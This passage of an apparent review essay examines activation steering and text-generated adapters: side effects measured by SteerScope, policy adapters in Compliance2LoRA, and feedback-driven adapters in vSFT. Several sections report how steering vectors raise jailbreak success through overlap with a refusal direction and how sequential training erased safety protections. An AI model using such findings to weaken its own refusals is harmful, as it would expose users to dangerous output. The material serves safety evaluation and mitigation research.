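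The relevance check would also be hard to transfer. "Do not give medical advice" shares no words with "How much ibuprofen can I take?", so the check would switch the adapter off for the kind of question the rule covers. To apply the rule, the chatbot has to combine it with its own knowledge that ibuprofen is a medicine. Zheng and colleagues tested SHINE on such combinations using facts, and it did badly. When a question required a fact from the model's own knowledge and then one from the adapter, the model usually stopped after retrieving its own fact, and it reached the final answer 3 percent of the time. In the reverse order, it reached the answer 0.3 percent of the time. With the new fact in the prompt instead of the adapter, it succeeded 80 to 83 percent of the time. A stronger adapter might not fix this, because the missing step is linking the two facts.

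The override tests also used small target models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. *Internalizer* (2026) has since generated document adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. In Wang's experiments with redefined words, larger models showed somewhat less interference from old meanings, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters and received the new meaning in the prompt.

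## What else changes in the target model besides what was requested?

An update strong enough to work can also change behavior that nobody asked to change. For example, if a gym manager asks a steerer to make the chatbot mention yoga classes, the chatbot might do so but also ignore members' questions, miscalculate membership fees, or become easier to talk into giving dangerous advice.

The main tests of HyperSteer (Sun and colleagues) and FLAS (Jin and colleagues) used only AxBench's three scores, for concept, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a test suite that covers much more, and applies it to 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2.

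### How SteerScope measures a side effect

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept score. Three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, compliance with explicit instructions such as word limits, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and two kinds of refusal error. The refusal errors are complying with harmful requests (jailbreaks) and refusing harmless ones.

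For each metric j, the side effect at steering strength α is the drop from the unsteered model's score, divided by the length s_j of the metric's scale:

d_j(α) = (x_j(0) − x_j(α)) / s_j

A positive d always means the model got worse, because the sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven values.

If steering lowers fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on its two-point scale, d is 0.10. If it also raises the share of successful jailbreaks from 5 to 35 percent, d for that metric is 0.30. If the other nine metrics don't change, the composite is 0.40/11, or about 0.036, which looks harmless even though more than a third of jailbreaks now succeed. Gains can also cancel losses. A steerer that makes the model more willing to answer everything will increase jailbreaks and reduce false refusals. If both change by 20 points, the composite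 stays the same. This is a realistic worry, because methods' rankings on false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with their rankings on most other metrics.

SteerScope tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths, including 14 settings for HyperSteer and five flow times for FLAS, and plotted the concept score against the composite. Where it needed a single setting, it used the one with the best average AxBench score. For HyperSteer this was 1.0 on both models, the strength its own network generates. HyperSteer's own strength was therefore about right on average for the AxBench score, and its side effects don't come simply from an operator turning it up too far.

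### Stronger effects at a higher cost

The baseline in these tests is Prompt Steering, in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each concept into a short prompt placed before the question. Several activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering, but on both models, every method that did so also had a larger composite side effect.

A-PSR trains a separate intervention for each concept and varies its strength from token to token. On the 9B model it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Most of that side effect was in areas that AxBench does not score. In a separate test on English questions at the same strength, A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.198 and fluency by 0.104, both of which AxBench does score. Those two losses would add only about 0.014 to the composite, so the other nine metrics probably account for nearly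 90 percent of the composite.

The result might have depended on giving all eleven metrics equal weight, so the team drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat Prompt Steering on both concept and side effects. When every combination of weights was equally likely, no method did in 99.8 percent of draws on the 2B model and 99.9 percent on the 9B. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, the figures fell to 89 and 92 percent. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has some chance of finding a method that beats a written prompt.

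### The same request in five languages

A change of language shows how a side effect can escape notice. The team kept the requests the same and asked the questions in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language, so Gemma's weaker Korean did not count against the steerer. The results on the 2B model, with an average over the four other languages, were:

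| | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, others | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, others | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Directly trained LoRA | 1.078 | 1.120 | 0.304 | 0.475 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.343 | 0.721 | 0.156 | 0.446 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 0.146 | 0.281 |

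HyperSteer put the concept into its answers as well in the other languages as in English, but its loss of relevance more than doubled and its loss of fluency nearly tripled. On a two-point scale, a relevance loss of 0.721 is equivalent to 36 of every 100 answers falling from full marks to zero. If a gym steered its model to mention yoga this way, Spanish-speaking members would hear about yoga as often as anyone else, but they would be much less likely to get an answer when they asked about closing time.

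A tester who checked only for the requested concept would compare 0.793 with 0.800 and pass HyperSteer, but would catch FLAS, whose concept gain fell by more than half. Such a check can also count damage as success, because strong steering often produces broken text that a judge looking for a trait such as hallucination can mistake for the trait (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

HyperSteer behaved similarly on the 9B model, where its concept gain rose slightly, from 1.246 to 1.317, while its relevance loss grew from 0.442 to 0.820. FLAS did much better there than on the 2B model, with a concept gain of 1.150 in English and 1.011 in the other languages. The chosen flow time may partly explain this, since it was 2.5 on the 2B model, beyond the range used in training, and 2 on the 9B.

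The larger losses on Korean questions are more likely to occur because the target model tolerates steering less well in another language, which would make them a side effect and not a reading error by the interpreter. HyperSteer's interpreter could misread Korean questions because it computes its vector partly from the question's activations and learned from English ones. But RePS, which trains one fixed vector per concept and has no interpreter, shows almost the same pattern on the 2B model. Its concept gain barely changed, from 0.919 in English to 0.893 in Korean, while its relevance loss rose from 0.479 to 0.820 and its fluency loss from 0.169 to 0.429.

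These figures are limited evidence about text-conditioned steerers. The team tested HyperSteer and FLAS on the same 500 concepts it trained them on, so the figures do not cover held-out requests, where the interpreter has to generalise. It also tested only a small, four-layer version of HyperSteer, and Sun and colleagues had found that performance improves with depth.

There is even less evidence for generated adapters. SteerScope includes directly trained LoRA adapters but no system that generates adapters from text. The closest result comes from Cheng, Shi and Li, who found that the TruthfulQA score dropped with an adapter generated from an unrelated document.

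### Side effects on safety

SteerScope also measured jailbreaks, false refusals, bias and truthfulness for HyperSteer and FLAS, but it reports the results only in graphs, without numerical values. The detailed safety numbers come from studies of ordinary steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting examples rather than from a written request.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as openness or self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusals. Without a jailbreak attack, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that the model answered by less than 15 percentage points. In one exception, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the share from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple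 jailbreak template raised it to 80 percent. Across all models and attacks, steering raised the share by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others.

A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Li and colleagues explain these changes by geometry. Earlier research had found a direction r in activation space that controls whether a model refuses. Adding a steering vector v moves the activation along that direction by

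v · r = ‖v‖ cos θ

where r has length 1 and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 therefore pushes the model two units away from refusing, whatever trait it was built for. In five of the six models, the cosine was closely related to the change in jailbreak success, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 under one of the attacks. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

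Subtracting this overlap with the refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little. In the five larger models, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by 15 to 25 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. The cosine with the refusal direction is still a good warning sign, but that direction probably accounts for only part of the effect.

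Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at a wider range of behaviour, with five methods, three main models and 18 datasets. None of the five methods takes a written request, and neither does the one that Li and colleagues tested. Siu and colleagues also combine side effects differently from SteerScope:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring the changes stops opposite ones from cancelling. Changes of +0.2 and −0.2 give an entanglement of 0.2, whereas their plain average is zero. The drawback is that an unrequested improvement counts the same as an equally large deterioration.

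Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case, while social behaviours such as flattery worsened by up to 76 percent. A developer who ran only reasoning benchmarks after steering would have missed the worst side effects. Steering to reduce hallucination also moved political opinions by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left, depending on the model. Some of the other findings are less relevant to everyday requests, because Siu and colleagues also steered models to stop refusing, which is itself a jailbreak.

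Narrow requests may also be unsafe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) concludes that benign steering can raise the risk of jailbreaks. Its tests included a vector for JSON output, chosen because a formatting rule has nothing to do with safety. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour typically shifted 22 to 33 others. In one model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

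Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for other methods that act on the residual stream, which include HyperSteer and FLAS. That seems reasonable, but each change an interpreter computes could overlap with refusal to a different degree, so an operator who has checked one request can't assume that the next is safe.

### Reducing the side effects

Some of this damage is avoidable. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, and without this filter entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the kind it was meant for. This worked well for refusal and hallucination but badly for bias, where the prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the vector was also applied to some of those.

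*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the requested behaviour, although finding it takes more than one known direction. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the target model instead. They replaced one MLP block with a substitute trained to produce the requested behaviour under steering, keep the model's answers to harmful requests unchanged under the same steering, and keep the model unchanged when steering is off. They then fitted ordinary steering vectors to the new block. With vectors meant to make a model more willing to accept correction, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 42.5 to 14.4 percent on Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0 to 12.9 percent on Gemma-3-12B, measured on three datasets not used in training.

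These results are evidence that steering's side effects can be avoided. However, the method protects only behaviour that the developer thought to include, and Yu and colleagues measured side effects only on harmful requests. The method might not have kept HyperSteer's answers in Korean relevant. HyperSteer would probably also need retraining, because it learned to steer the original network.

### A readable step between the request and the model

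Prompt Steering also uses two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 can misinterpret a request, as any interpreter can, but a reviewer can check the prompt it writes once and then use that prompt for every question. This isn't possible with HyperSteer's vectors.

Readable text can also help explain a side effect. The template given to DeepSeek asks for prompts that bring in the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context", so some loss of relevance is by design. SteerScope includes a cruder baseline, one fixed sentence that tells the model to work in the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 2B model, this sentence produced a smaller concept gain than DeepSeek's prompts (0.765 against 0.957) and nearly three times the relevance loss (0.304 against 0.111). Someone who saw irrelevant answers could find the words responsible and delete them. HyperSteer learned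 a similar tolerance for irrelevance from its training answers, but it outputs a vector, which has no words to delete.

But a readable prompt protects better against misread requests than against side effects. An operator can read it to see how the interpreter understood the request, but not to learn how the target model will react. Nobody could have predicted a relevance loss of 0.111 by reading the prompts. To find side effects, an operator has to test the configured model, whichever method produced it.

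Steering also has advantages over prompting. An operator can strengthen or weaken a vector by a chosen amount, whereas rewording a prompt has unpredictable effects. At low strengths, some methods improved scores on unrelated tests. Steering can also have stronger effects. In English on the 9B model, HyperSteer reached a concept gain of 1.246 and FLAS 1.150, compared with 1.084 for Prompt Steering. Steering may therefore suit someone who needs a concept to appear in nearly every answer and can accept some damage elsewhere.

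The second advantage is smaller than it looks, because the crude fixed sentence reached 1.453 on the same model, more than any steering method at its chosen strength. However, its relevance loss was high, at 0.514, while A-PSR reached 1.410 with a loss of only 0.198. Sun and colleagues correctly add that models can forget a prompt or users can jailbreak their way past it, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a steering vector can itself make a jailbreak easier.

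An operator may be able to have both a readable step and an adjustable one. A-PSR begins with the same kind of DeepSeek prompt as Prompt Steering and uses that prompt to train its intervention. A reviewer can therefore read the interpretation before training starts, and the operator can still set the strength afterwards. However, A-PSR needs a training run for every new request, which HyperSteer and FLAS were built to avoid.

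## What happens when the instruction is a safety rule?

An operator may want different safety rules for adults and children, or for different countries. If eight rules can each be on or off, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. Putting the rules in the prompt avoids this but requires more computation for every answer. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built an interpreter that generates an adapter for whichever combination the operator selects. With a 7-billion-parameter target model, queries averaged 577 tokens, compared with 2,082 when the rules were in the prompt.

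### From policy texts to one adapter

Compliance2LoRA has nine policy texts. Eight of them cover harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. The ninth, "Benign", tells the model that it can answer if the prompt breaks none of the other rules. A frozen embedding model turns each text into a vector, and trained attention layers combine the vectors. A mask controls which policies take part. In a standard attention layer, policy i gets the weight

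a_i = m_i e^{s_i} / Σ_j m_j e^{s_j}

where s_i is a score that the layer computes for the policy, and m_i is 1 if the policy is on and 0 if it is off. A policy that is off has no weight, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the operator switches off the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The generator feeds the attention output at the position of the "Benign" text into an MLP, which produces LoRA matrices for seven kinds of weight matrix in the target model. Every layer of the target model gets the same adapter, whereas Text-to-LoRA generates a different one for each layer.

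The target models were two versions of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each harmful prompt in the training set, Pathmanathan and Huang had the target model write four answers: with all the policies in its prompt, all except the most relevant one, only the most relevant one, and none. They used the template to instruct the model to cite the policies it relied on. They then removed the policies from the prompt and trained the generator to make the target model reproduce each answer when the mask matched the policies that had been in the prompt for that answer.

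A second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. The preference pairs were:

| Policies switched on | Policies behind the preferred answer | Policies behind the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | All except the relevant one |
| All except the relevant one | All except the relevant one | All |
| Only the relevant one | Only the relevant one | None |
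| None | None | Only the relevant one |

The answer preferred under one mask is rejected under another, so a generator that always produced the same adapter could not satisfy all four pairs. Text-to-LoRA's training has no such safeguard.

### Safety with the policies on and off

The table gives the share of answers to held-out harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled safe. "Direct training" means fine-tuning the target model on answers written with the policies in the prompt, a method called deliberative alignment.

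| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Direct training | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA, all policies on | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Compliance2LoRA, relevant policy off (first training stage only) | 0.839 | 0.909 |

With all policies on, the adapter cut the 7B model's unsafe answers from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. It beat direct training by only 0.006 on that model. The comparison with prompting needs some caution, because the paper reports the same rates, 0.875 and 0.936, for prompting and for a version of Compliance2LoRA that learned from only part of the data and had the relevant policy switched off. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

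Most of the improvement remained when the relevant policy was switched off, as the last row of the table shows. The 1.5B model was still 0.131 above the base model, or 68 percent of the full gain of 0.193, and the 7B model kept 62 percent of its gain. Much of the adapter's effect therefore seems to be general caution, just as much of Text-to-LoRA's gain did not depend on the task description. These shares are rough because the final system also had the DPO stage, which may have made it respond more strongly to the mask.

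A model that refused every request would score 1.0 on this test, but the written policies also permit some answers. The one on crime, for instance, lets the model explain how famous hackers operated historically. Pathmanathan and Huang say the adapter does not sacrifice task performance, but they report no test of whether it preserves such permissions, refuses harmless requests or lowers general ability.

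They also switched off policies in pairs. Training had covered four kinds of mask: all on, one off, one on and none on. That makes at most 18 of the 256 combinations, and none with exactly two policies off. A GPT model read the 7B model's reasoning and counted the test prompts on which it explicitly considered each policy:

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
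| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

The mask works on pairs that weren't in its training data, but it doesn't switch a policy off completely. About a quarter of the reasoning about misinformation remained, along with about half of the reasoning about privacy and two thirds of the reasoning about sexual content. This may not be a fault in the adapter, because removing the same policies from a prompt left similar amounts, and a model can reason about privacy without a written policy on it.

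The rise from 266 to 359 is harder to explain. When the operator switched off the privacy and sexual content policies, the 7B model considered misinformation 35 percent more often. One possible cause is the attention formula, which gives the remaining policies more weight when others are removed. But the formula cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1.5B model's count fell from 173 to 138. When the policies were in the prompt instead, removing the same two lowered the 7B model's misinformation count from 226 to 143.

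### When the base model hides a missing rule

Switching off the sexual-content policy made the 7B model reason less about that policy, but its answers to the held-out prompts stayed safe. Pathmanathan and Huang explain that the base model had already learned to refuse such requests, with or without a policy to reason about. They give the same explanation for violence, where switching off the policy also made little difference.

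One of their published examples suggests that other policies can also make up for a missing one. The request was "Arrange a meeting for sex." With every policy on, the model cited the sexual-content policy and refused. With that policy and the privacy policy off, it cited the policies on harassment and violence, even though it had noted that the request wasn't directly about violence. Both answers contained the same refusal sentence, so someone who saw only that sentence could not have told which policies were on.

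So a safe answer may be weak evidence that the model applied a rule. Its value as evidence depends on the ratio

P(safe answer | rule applied) / P(safe answer | rule not applied)

At the 7B model's rates, a safe answer is 0.976/0.909, or about 1.07, times as likely with the relevant policy on as with it off. If the answers are independent, 20 safe answers in a row are still only about four times as likely with the policy on. For sexual content the ratio is close to 1, and no number of ordinary test prompts would show whether the policy is on.

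A gym manager might request an adapter with the rule "do not give medical advice." If the target model already declines most medical questions, an adapter that does nothing will pass the manager's test. The missing rule would matter only when a member phrased a medical question in a way that the model did not already decline. A rule that requires something the base model does not already do, such as referring every medical question to a named clinic, is much easier to check.

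Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat, but the reasons it gives can be misleading. In another example, the request was for intimate details of a famous rapper's drug addiction. With all policies on, the model refused, citing mainly the self-harm policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, it gave dates for a relapse and several stays in rehab, although the self-harm policy was still on. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but if the mask caused the change, the policy the model mainly cited was not the one that made the difference.

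An operator can also mistakenly switch off a policy the service needs. If the policies are in the prompt, a reviewer can see that a paragraph is missing. With Compliance2LoRA, the prompt contains only the user's question, whichever policies are on. The operator should log the mask, a short row of ones and zeros that is far easier to read than an adapter. But the log records only which policies the operator selected, so it would look normal even if the generator had failed to turn one of them into an effective adapter.

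### Reading a policy or recognising it

Compliance2LoRA's name for its task is alignment on "arbitrary policy subsets". The subsets can be arbitrary, but the policies come from a fixed list. Every training example used the same nine texts, and the embedding model was frozen, so each policy always reached the generator as the same vector. The adapter therefore depended only on the mask m:

ΔW = F(m)

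Nine random vectors would probably have worked about as well as the nine embeddings. The wording of the policies affected training through the example answers, which the target model wrote with the policies in its context. The generator only had to learn which answers went with which embedding.

Pathmanathan and Huang did not test reworded, new or conflicting policies, or policies with a changed exception. Suppose an operator edited the text on crime to let a locksmiths' school ask about picking locks. The embedding would change a little, but the generator's training didn't cover how that change should affect the adapter. The generator might well produce nearly the same adapter, in which case the school's questions would still be refused.

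A model can learn to apply a rule without learning much about it, as another way of training policies into weights shows. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind SHINE) fine-tuned models on business policies without a hypernetwork and replaced each document in the prompt with an arbitrary identifier. On the most complex workflows, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 53 percent of tasks with the policy in its prompt, while the paper's best method reached 47 percent with only the identifier.

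However, that model's success rate was 25 percent when new rules replaced part of the trained policy and 5 percent when they replaced all of it. Prompting stayed at 53 percent in both cases. Increasing the number of worked examples in training from 1,000 to 30,000 raised task success from 16 to 47 percent but lowered the model's score on questions about the policy from 59 to 13 out of 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training tends to hard-code solutions to tasks. Their identifiers carried no meaning, so the model had nothing to read at that point, but a generator that only ever receives nine fixed vectors is in much the same position.

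### Related systems for images

Compliance2LoRA seems to be the only published system that generates safety adapters for language models from written policies. Abdalla and colleagues used Zhyper to make models write in line with a culture's norms, for example "like a European", but those norms concern values more than prohibitions. The most similar systems remove concepts such as nudity or a particular artist's style from image generators.

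*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko et al., 2026) trains a hypernetwork that takes the embedding of the user's image prompt. If the prompt contains a forbidden concept, the hypernetwork generates an adapter that steers the image towards something else. For other prompts, it learns to output an adapter close to zero. In a test on airplanes, ships and birds, a classifier still recognised the forbidden object in 6.6 percent of images when the prompt used its usual name. When the prompt used a synonym absent from training, the figure was 7.7 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the original model.

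That is better evidence of generalisation than Compliance2LoRA offers, but it covers only words with similar meanings, which the encoder already places close together. UnHype also receives no written rule. The developer decides what to forbid while training the hypernetwork, and nobody can add an exception afterwards, such as one for medical illustrations.

*HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for 14 concepts and showed that updating the interpreter itself can remove a safeguard. Its generator learns to copy adapters that each erase one concept. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector counted 621 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified model. When the researchers trained the generator on all 14 concepts together, its adapters reduced the count to 359, about the same as the 357 with a directly trained adapter. When they trained it on the concepts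 one after another, starting with nudity, the count was 666, so learning the other 13 had completely removed the protection.

The same happened with everyday objects. A generator trained on all the concepts together let the forbidden object through in 3.9 percent of cases. When it was trained on one concept after another, the rate for the object that came first was 69 percent. An operator who added a tenth policy to Compliance2LoRA by training only on new examples could lose the first nine this way, and the policy texts, the mask and the users' prompts would look the same as before. HyperErase's results suggest that mixing the old training examples with the new ones would prevent this loss.

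HyperErase also relies explicitly on recognition. The generator predicted poorly how strong each adapter should be, so the researchers gave it a stored average strength for each of the 14 concepts. Any other concept would have no stored strength. They also corrected for shrinkage in the generated weights. Without these corrections, the count of exposed body parts rose from 359 to 464, which is a strength error.

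### Training a model to read the policy

Research on guard models, which check another model's behaviour for violations, suggests how a model could be trained to read a rule. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards that receive the operator's policy as text along with a record of an AI agent's actions. Some of their training examples keep the agent's behaviour the same but change a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, and change the verdict if necessary. Others shuffle the rules or give them new labels, so a guard cannot learn that rule 3 always concerns privacy.

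This training greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard, which started from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard with a fixed list of risks. On the new test set, where guessing would score 50 percent, the original guard scored 58.9 percent, even with the operator's policy in its input, and AdaGuard scored 89.5 percent. The test examples came from the same process as the training data, which favours AdaGuard, but it also scored 76.8 percent on a separate benchmark, up from 51.9 percent for the original guard. It still missed about a quarter of the violations there, so the training did not make it reliable at applying policies.

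A guard can refer back to the policy in its prompt, but a generator's target model cannot, so the result may not fully apply to generators. Developers could still build the same kind of examples for Compliance2LoRA. They would change an exception in a policy, have the target model write new answers with the changed text in its prompt, and train the generator to produce an adapter that matches those answers. Pathmanathan and Huang already collect answers this way, so the main additional work would be writing the policy variants and generating answers for each one.

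## What happens when models write the instructions and adapters are combined?

People write the policies that Compliance2LoRA uses and can check them before an adapter is generated. In *vSFT*, a language model writes part of the interpreter's input while an agent is working, and nobody reads it before it takes effect. Developers can also merge the resulting adapters into one, so a misreading that would have lasted for one attempt might stay in the model.

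### Learning from a failed attempt

One of the two main tests of vSFT is ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks that *LatentSkill* also used. Each task, such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave, goes through a loop:

1. The hypernetwork turns the system prompt, some worked examples and any feedback so far into an adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with that adapter. Its own input contains only the task and the events of the current attempt.
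3. If the agent fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt and writes feedback. This consists of a diagnosis of the failure and a "skill", meaning advice that might also help on other tasks.
4. The feedback joins a short queue, which drops its oldest entry when full, and the loop starts again.

The adapter for attempt t is therefore

ΔW_t = h(p, F, M_t)

where p is the system prompt, F the examples and M_t the feedback in the queue. Each new adapter replaces the previous one. The loop ends when the agent succeeds or has failed ten times.

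The hypernetwork has Doc-to-LoRA's architecture and starts from the weights that Doc-to-LoRA learned on documents. With those weights alone, success was near zero, so training on documents was not enough to produce usable instructions. ALFWorld's system prompt requires the agent to write exactly one line per turn and choose from a fixed list of commands. An adapter that lets the model answer questions about these rules without making it obey them would fail almost every task, but the result doesn't show whether that was the cause.

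The *vSFT* team therefore retrained the hypernetwork. They first ran an agent with the prompt, examples and feedback in its context and kept the final attempt at each task it completed. They then removed that text from the context and trained the hypernetwork to make the agent repeat the successful actions. This method keeps successful attempts whether or not the agent followed the text. If an agent ignored a piece of feedback and still succeeded, the hypernetwork learned to ignore that feedback too. Such cases may be common, since *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents often ignore or misuse condensed lessons from past attempts.

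The table compares vSFT with Reflexion, an earlier method that puts the same kind of feedback in the prompt. The second benchmark, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. In every row, Qwen3-4B is both the agent and its own supervisor.

| | ALFWorld, average success (%) | WebShop, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
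| vSFT, one attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| Reflexion, up to ten attempts | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

An agent that tries again may succeed by luck, so some of the gain from retrying has little to do with feedback. The team checked this on an agent that had already had reinforcement learning. In the usual setting, vSFT raised the agent's ALFWorld average from 75.8 to 84.3 percent. With nine attempts and no feedback, the agent reached 86.1 percent, and vSFT with a similarly larger budget reached 88.7. The lead of vSFT over Reflexion also shrank, from 6.2 points to 2.2. Feedback still helped, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

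### The drop on two-object tasks

On the first attempt, the adapter contains only the system prompt and examples because there is no feedback yet. Success averaged 64.7 percent, but results differed widely between tasks. Success at heating an object rose from 62.5 to 93.8 percent on the seen tasks, which resemble the training tasks, and from 43.5 to 91.3 percent on tasks in unfamiliar settings. But success at placing two objects fell from 50.0 to 16.7 percent on the seen tasks and from 47.1 to 17.7 percent on the unfamiliar ones. The combined fall, from 20 of 41 tasks to 7, is unlikely to be chance. Retries raised success at placing two objects to 91.7 percent on the seen tasks and 76.5 percent on the unfamiliar ones.

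The adapter may have lost an instruction that matters for these tasks, such as going back for the second object. This is an inference, because the published results don't show what the agent did wrong in the failed attempts, and other explanations also fit.

Training on successful attempts might cause the problem even without an interpreter. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same agent scored only 11.8 percent on two-object tasks in unfamiliar settings. But it scored 70.8 percent on the same tasks in settings it had seen, so training on successful attempts can't easily explain both drops.

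The adapter could also have the right content but be too weak. *LatentSkill* used the same written skill for one-object and two-object tasks, but the two-object tasks worked best at a higher adapter strength.

The adapter may instead have conveyed the worked examples too strongly. In *LatentSkill*, adding examples to Qwen3-8B's prompt raised its average on the seen tasks from 43.6 to 50.0 percent but lowered its success rate on tasks with two objects from 29.2 to 12.5 percent. An adapter that gives the examples more weight than the rules could have the same effect.

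I find a side effect at least as plausible as a lost instruction.

*vSFT* also tests an adapter on unrelated tasks with long texts. The adapter was generated from ALFWorld's system prompt and examples, the same input as on a first attempt. The score for looking up a value by its key fell from 54.6 to 12.4, and the score for multi-step lookups fell from 40.0 to 19.5, although a multiple-choice score rose from 17.8 to 64.3. An ALFWorld agent has to keep track of more of its own history when it has two objects to place. If the adapter made that harder, the result would look just like a forgotten instruction.

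With Qwen3-8B, the generated adapters in *LatentSkill* raised success on seen two-object tasks from 29.2 to 75.0 percent, so generated adapters don't always harm such tasks. The harm under vSFT is therefore more likely to come from the hypernetwork, its training or its input than from the use of adapters.

*vSFT* tested the retrained hypernetwork on a request much like "answer only in valid JSON", using real JSON schemas from GitHub, which list the fields and data types that an output must have. With the generated adapters, Qwen3-4B complied with the syntax and the schema more often than with in-context instructions or with adapters from the original document hypernetwork. The gap was largest on the hard schemas. This is some of the best evidence that an interpreter can read a formatting instruction, since a model can hardly guess the field names. Part of the gain may still come from ALFWorld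 training, which favours short, strictly formatted output whatever the schema. Testing adapters generated from the wrong schema would show how much.

### Requests that a model wrote

Model-written feedback adds a second source of error. The supervisor may misdiagnose the failure, and then even an interpreter that converts the diagnosis accurately will produce an adapter that addresses the wrong problem.

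Replacing the supervisor made a moderate difference. On WebShop, success ranged from 49.0 percent when the agent supervised itself to 56.0 percent with GLM-5.1. More capable supervisors did not always do better. GLM-5.2, for example, reached only 52.4 percent. The interpreter may be unable to use better advice, but the agent's own limits could also explain this.

More text can make things worse. Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, built a system in which a "scout" model explores an unfamiliar website and writes a short manual. A frozen encoder turns the manual into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to choose how much of each existing adapter to use:

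ΔW = c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + … + c_KΔW_K

The success rate on an encyclopedia site fell from 24.7 percent when the scout had tried one task there to 18.3 percent after three and 17.2 percent after five. On a news site, the extra tasks made almost no difference. The longer record may have blurred the manual's single vector, though Ishmam and colleagues didn't test that. Their design limits the damage from a misreading because the network can only mix adapters that developers have already trained and tested.

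The wording of instructions also affects results, and a model rarely phrases the same advice the same way twice. *LatentSkill* tested paraphrased versions of its skills on ALFWorld. Success fell from 74.3 to 67.9 percent with adapters, and from 52.9 to 50.7 percent with the skills in the prompt. The adapters still performed much better, but they lost more from paraphrasing, which should have made no difference.

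### Errors that retries can correct

In vSFT, feedback changes the text the interpreter receives on a retry, whereas unchanged text would reproduce the same faulty adapter. If the adapter doesn't encode the instruction to fetch a second object, the agent stops after one, and the supervisor writes that it should have continued. The interpreter then receives the instruction again in different words.

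This works only for errors that the success signal detects. The supervisor receives the system prompt along with the failed attempt, so it could notice a broken rule. But the loop ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so an agent that breaks a rule and still completes the task gets no feedback.

Retries can even favour a misreading. Suppose the gym manager's chatbot learns this way, and an answer counts as a success when the member marks the question as answered. The adapter loses the "not" in "do not give medical advice" 10 percent of the time. Members who ask about painkillers mark the question as answered 80 percent of the time if the chatbot names a dose and 30 percent of the time if it declines. The share of successes that come from a misread adapter is then

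(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

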